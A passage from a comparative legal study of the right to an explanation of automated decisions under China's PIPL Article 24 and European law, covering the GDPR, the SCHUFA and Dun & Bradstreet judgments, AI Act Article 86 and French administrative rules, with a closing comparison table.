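Reported judgments that apply paragraph 3 are hard to find, and the suits that other scholars mention raise only related issues. An describes a lawyer from Nanjing who sued the shopping platform Pinduoduo to force it to disclose the algorithm behind "砍一刀", a promotion in which users recruit friends to bring down a price. The case came before a court of first instance on 17 January 2022. According to a news report that An cites, the lawyer alleged fraud, and the company replied that its page could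 display only a limited number of digits. An presents the suit as a sign that people fear becoming tools for attracting customers, not as a precedent on Article 24. Disclosing the algorithm would also be a different remedy from explaining one user's result.

Price discrimination has produced disputes under the neighbouring rule in paragraph 1. Wen Shiyang and Zhu Haoyu report in *从消费者权到个人信息保护* (2025) that consumers very rarely win these cases. Platforms have also found new ways to discriminate, such as excluding regular customers from promotions. An explanation could help a customer prove that a price difference was unreasonable, but one overpriced purchase may not have the significant effect that paragraph 3 requires. On the public side, Xixin Wang knows of no suits.

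### Where Lin disagrees

Lin and Zhang Linghan mostly discuss different cases. Zhang's commercial explanation right and separate concern with administrative due process are compatible with Lin's division. They might disagree about whether an agency's duties come from the PIPL or from administrative law, but this would matter to a person seeking an explanation mainly when one of the two did not apply.

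Lin disagrees with Lü only in part. Lin can accept informed consent as a reason for companies to explain how they use data, but not as the standard for agencies, because an agency that acts without consent would then have little to explain. Lin and Ding disagree about whether a single idea can support the right against both companies and agencies. If trust can exist where people have no choice, Ding has a common basis for the right, and Lin's division becomes a matter of detail. If Huang is right that it cannot, public decisions need a separate basis. Huang is not otherwise Lin's opponent, because Huang writes about the nature of trust rather than the content of paragraph 3.

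Liu Binhua and Zhao Chenchen would let judges adjust the explanation case by case, whereas Lin wants the law to separate two kinds of decision first. Lin's approach is more predictable, but theirs works better when a platform is powerful or a public decision is trivial. The two approaches conflict only in private cases, because Liu and Zhao's test ends in civil liability.

Lin conflicts most sharply with An, because a refused borrower's dignity does not depend on whether a private company or a government agency made the decision. Lin could still use dignity to set a minimum standard for both, and require agencies to also give the legal grounds for their decisions. But An's argument rules out a standard for private companies so low that a bank could describe its scoring system without telling an applicant why it refused her.

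## How the European debate compares

Article 24 of the PIPL at least makes clear that people can ask for an explanation. The GDPR is less clear, and European scholars disputed for several years whether it contained such a right. The Court of Justice of the EU has since settled much of that dispute in two cases about credit scores. Both cases concerned private companies, so answering Lin's question about public bodies also requires looking at other parts of European law.

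### What the GDPR provides

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller (the GDPR's term for what the Chinese law calls a processor) must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 22 does not mention an explanation.

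Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require a controller that makes such automated decisions to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences for the person. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to volunteer this information, and Article 15 lets the person request it. Only Recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision itself, as one of the safeguards people should have. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own.

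Much of this goes back to the Data Protection Directive of 1995. Cotogni (2024) recounts in *The Explainability of Automated Decision-Making* that the directive already gave people access to "the logic involved", but its only other safeguard was a chance to put their point of view. The GDPR requires "meaningful" information about that logic and adds the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. Cotogni also notes an assumption behind the debate, that people usually have no right to an explanation of a *human* decision unless a law provides one. This assumption is broadly true of banks, but much less so of government offices.

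### The dispute of 2017

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi published *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* in 2017. They distinguished explanations of how a system works from explanations of its individual decisions, and argued that the GDPR guarantees only a limited form of the first.

Their argument about Article 22 relied partly on the drafting history. The European Parliament had wanted the article itself to include an explanation of the decision, but the final text mentions one only in the recital, and they took this to be deliberate. They argued that Articles 13 and 14 do not provide a right to such an explanation either, because the controller must usually give the information those articles require before it makes a decision. They read Article 15 the same way, because it uses the same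 words and refers to "envisaged" consequences, which suggests consequences that have not yet happened. They called the result a right to be informed, and suggested that legislators add a proper right to explanation to Article 22.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that Articles 13 to 15 are binding and that information about the logic of a decision is an explanation, whatever the GDPR calls it. The information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, so it must at least help them use their other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that the system can be neatly separated from the decision, because if no human takes part, someone who knows the system's logic and input data can work out why it produced its result.

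The timing argument is fairly strong for Article 13 but weak for Article 15, since a person can use Article 15 after a refusal. Selbst and Powles's last point is true in principle, but few applicants could reconstruct their own result from a general account of a complicated model. Their case therefore depends mostly on what "meaningful" requires, and the Court of Justice addressed that question eight years later.

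### When a credit score is a decision

The earlier case, the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some she thought was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

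The data protection authority in the state of Hesse took no action, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. The Court of Justice held that it was, as long as the score played a "determining role" in whether the person got credit. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

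The Court worried that if only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank usually could not, because it lacked the information. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so a controller can breach it even if nobody objects. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring.

SCHUFA did not settle the 2017 dispute, however. Drawing on Recital 71, the Court listed what a law authorising automated decisions must provide, including human intervention, the chance to comment and the right to challenge the decision. It left an explanation out of this list, although the recital names one alongside the other safeguards. Because the list was only a minimum, the omission did not rule out a right to an explanation.

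### What the company must explain

In the next case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the judgment. An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give the customer meaningful information about the logic involved. Datenrecht.ch, a Swiss data law site that reproduces parts of the judgment, reports that the company had told the customer only that it weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The court responsible for enforcing the 2019 ruling then asked the Court of Justice what the company had to provide.

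In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their personal data the controller used and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse the controller from explaining it. The Court linked this right to Article 22, since people need the information to comment on a decision or contest it. This is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued.

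The Court also suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which is the counterfactual method An Jincheng describes. Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed this method with Chris Russell soon after denying that the GDPR contained a right to an explanation.

This goes beyond a system-level explanation but isn't a full justification. The company must tell the customer which data it used and how, but it need not show that using them was sensible. Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, still describe Articles 13 to 15 as mainly information rights that don't establish a right to a detailed explanation. Even on that reading, the company in the Austrian case arguably owed the customer much more than it gave.

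The Court left trade secrets to be decided case by case. A controller that thinks an explanation would reveal one must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that the GDPR precludes rules like Austria's, which generally excluded access when it would endanger a trade secret. Outside review seems better than letting the company judge its own claim, but it does little for someone who never complains, because no authority or court will then look at what the company withheld.

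### Article 86 and the two Omnibus proposals

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains an express right to an explanation. Article 86, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, requires "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer, which is the company or public authority that uses the system, must provide them. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

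The right covers only decisions based on the output of high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment, public benefits and law enforcement. It excludes decisions based on systems used in critical infrastructure. EU or national law can make further exceptions. Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so, as AlgoSoc points out, it matters only to the extent that the GDPR doesn't give the person an explanation.

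Article 86 of the AI Act adds to the GDPR mainly by covering decisions in which a human takes a real part, which Article 24 of the PIPL also covers. It also extends to the main elements of the decision, which may include reasons unrelated to the program. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, which campaigned for the right, wants the explanations to let consumers challenge decisions effectively, but Article 86 doesn't set that standard.

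On its wording, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act already applies, though its start date is hard to say for certain. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, became law in July 2026. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the amended Act applies generally from 2 August 2026, but the first three sections of Chapter III don't apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so this delay doesn't cover it, and Steptoe, a law firm, notes that the amendment doesn't change the dates of obligations it doesn't address.

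The rule classifying Annex III systems as high-risk has been postponed until December 2027, so a deployer could argue that no system is high-risk under Annex III before then and there is nothing to explain. A person seeking an explanation could answer that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists. Even if that answer succeeds, the right may not be much use yet, because the duties to tell people that they are subject to such a system and to give deployers the information they need to understand it have also been postponed.

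The Commission also proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR, in a separate proposal of November 2025. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that this would abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, the draft that member states discussed in the Council in early 2026 no longer included the change. This made an amendment less likely but still possible, since the Council and Parliament had yet to agree on a final text.

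### Whether public bodies owe more

None of the provisions discussed so far sets a higher standard for public bodies. The GDPR and Article 86 both cover a county office and a bank, much as Article 24 does. In some ways the GDPR is less strict for the office. Its Article 23 allows national laws to restrict people's rights, including access to information, for purposes such as taxation and social security, if the restrictions are necessary and proportionate. Article 83 also lets each country decide whether its public authorities can be fined.

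The stricter rules come mostly from administrative law. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the EU's administration to give reasons for its decisions. National authorities have a similar duty under general principles when they apply EU law, and under their own administrative law in most other cases. Zhang Qingbo similarly argues that Chinese agencies' duties to explain come largely from statutes other than the PIPL.

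Such duties don't always extend to automated decisions. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act generally requires reasons for written decisions, but makes an exception for those issued with automatic equipment if the circumstances don't call for reasons. The exception may be harmless for a routine tax assessment that accepts everything the taxpayer declared, but it would be much harder to defend if a program had inferred undeclared income.

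The Court of Justice went further in *Ligue des droits humains*, decided in June 2022. A Belgian human rights group had challenged Belgium's law implementing an EU directive on airline passenger data. Under the directive, national units compare passengers' data with police databases and "pre-determined criteria" to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The Court held that because the criteria must be pre-determined, the units cannot use self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human review. It reasoned that with an opaque system, it might be impossible to understand why the program had picked someone out, and the passenger could lose the right to an effective remedy in court.

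The authorities do not have to reveal the criteria during the administrative procedure, but they must let passengers understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to sue. If a passenger sues, the court must be able to examine the grounds and evidence, including the criteria. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless state security prevents it.

Chiou Wen-tsong (邱文聰, 2025), a legal scholar at Academia Sinica in Taiwan, takes the case as a sign of the Court's doubts about machine learning in public decisions. In *智慧政府資料驅動決策的法治挑戰*, Chiou takes a less sweeping position, arguing that systems that learn to imitate legal reasoning can be compatible with the rule of law under certain conditions, but that systems that search data for hidden correlations keep giving the state new reasons to intervene, beyond what existing law can control. A self-learning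 passenger screening system would be a good example of the second type. It is less clear whether the judgment applies to an allowance office, because the Court was interpreting a particular directive on mass screening. But the judgment restricts which systems the state may use, whereas the Dun & Bradstreet judgment only requires a company to explain the system it has chosen.

France comes closest to the separate public standard that Lin proposes. Under its code on relations between the public and the administration, an authority that bases an individual decision on an algorithm has to mention this in the decision, even if an official was involved. On request, it must explain in an intelligible form:

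- how, and how much, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- which data it processed, and where they came from
- the parameters and, where appropriate, their weights, as applied to the person
- the operations it carried out.

The French rule resembles Zhang's list, except that Zhang would have the agency send the explanation without waiting for a request. French law exempts legally protected secrets, including those that protect the detection of offences, so a tax office could probably keep its methods of selecting suspects secret.

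Fully automated decisions face a stricter test. France's Constitutional Council ruled in June 2018 that the authority must be able to explain to the person, in detail, how it applied the algorithm to them. An authority therefore can't rely solely on a system that revises its own rules without the authority's control and validation. It also can't rely solely on an algorithm if disclosing how it works would reveal a protected secret, including a contractor's. This rule on secrets is more demanding than anything in the GDPR or the PIPL.

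European law does not draw a simple line between public and private, however. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work gives people who work through platforms a right to an explanation and human review of automated decisions about them. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A courier whose account the platform suspends is entitled to written reasons, which many private customers could not demand. The platform owes the courier these reasons because it controls the courier's work. This is close to how Yang Jianxun treats platforms.

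### Trigger, content and remedy

The table compares Article 24's right to an explanation with the European provisions nearest to it.

| | PIPL Article 24 | GDPR Article 15 | AI Act Article 86 | French administrative code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | Companies and public bodies | Companies and public bodies | Companies and public bodies using listed systems | Public administration |
| If a human took a real part | Still applies | Generally no duty to explain | Still applies | Still applies |
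| What they must explain | Unspecified | Which personal data counted, and how | The system's role and the decision's main elements | Data, parameters and weights in the person's case |
| If they don't | Lawsuit after a refused request | Complaint to the data protection authority, or lawsuit | Complaint to the market surveillance authority | Complaint to the access commission, then the administrative court |

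Of the three general laws, the PIPL has the right to an explanation that applies most broadly. Unlike the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be solely automated, and unlike the AI Act, it does not limit the right to listed systems. The SCHUFA judgment narrows the gap with the GDPR a little, because it treats a score that nearly always decides the outcome as an automated decision, even if a bank employee signs the refusal.

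Chinese law may still have the gap that the Court of Justice closed in SCHUFA. If an independent credit agency produces the score and a bank makes the decision, the bank owes the explanation under Article 24 but may not know how the agency reached the score. The supplier's duty to help under Article 59 does not cover an agency that scores people for its own purposes. A Chinese court could treat the score itself as a decision, as the Court of Justice did, but the definition in Article 73 mentions assessing a person *and* making a decision, which makes that reading harder to support.

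The European standard is now more definite about what an explanation must contain. A Chinese court could adopt the Dun & Bradstreet test within the wording of Article 24, since "explanation" can easily include which data affected the decision and how. The court could also review a claimed trade secret privately, though it would need a basis in Chinese procedural law.

The remedies differ more than the texts suggest. Under the GDPR, a lender can use a fully automated system to decide on loans if the contract or consent exception applies. An applicant it rejects can get a human to intervene and can contest the result, and an explanation clearly helps her do so. The PIPL's right to refuse an automated decision gives her no clear way to make the bank reconsider, even with a good explanation. The two legal systems differ less when a public office rejects her application, because in both she could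 challenge the rejection itself and use the office's reasons to do so.
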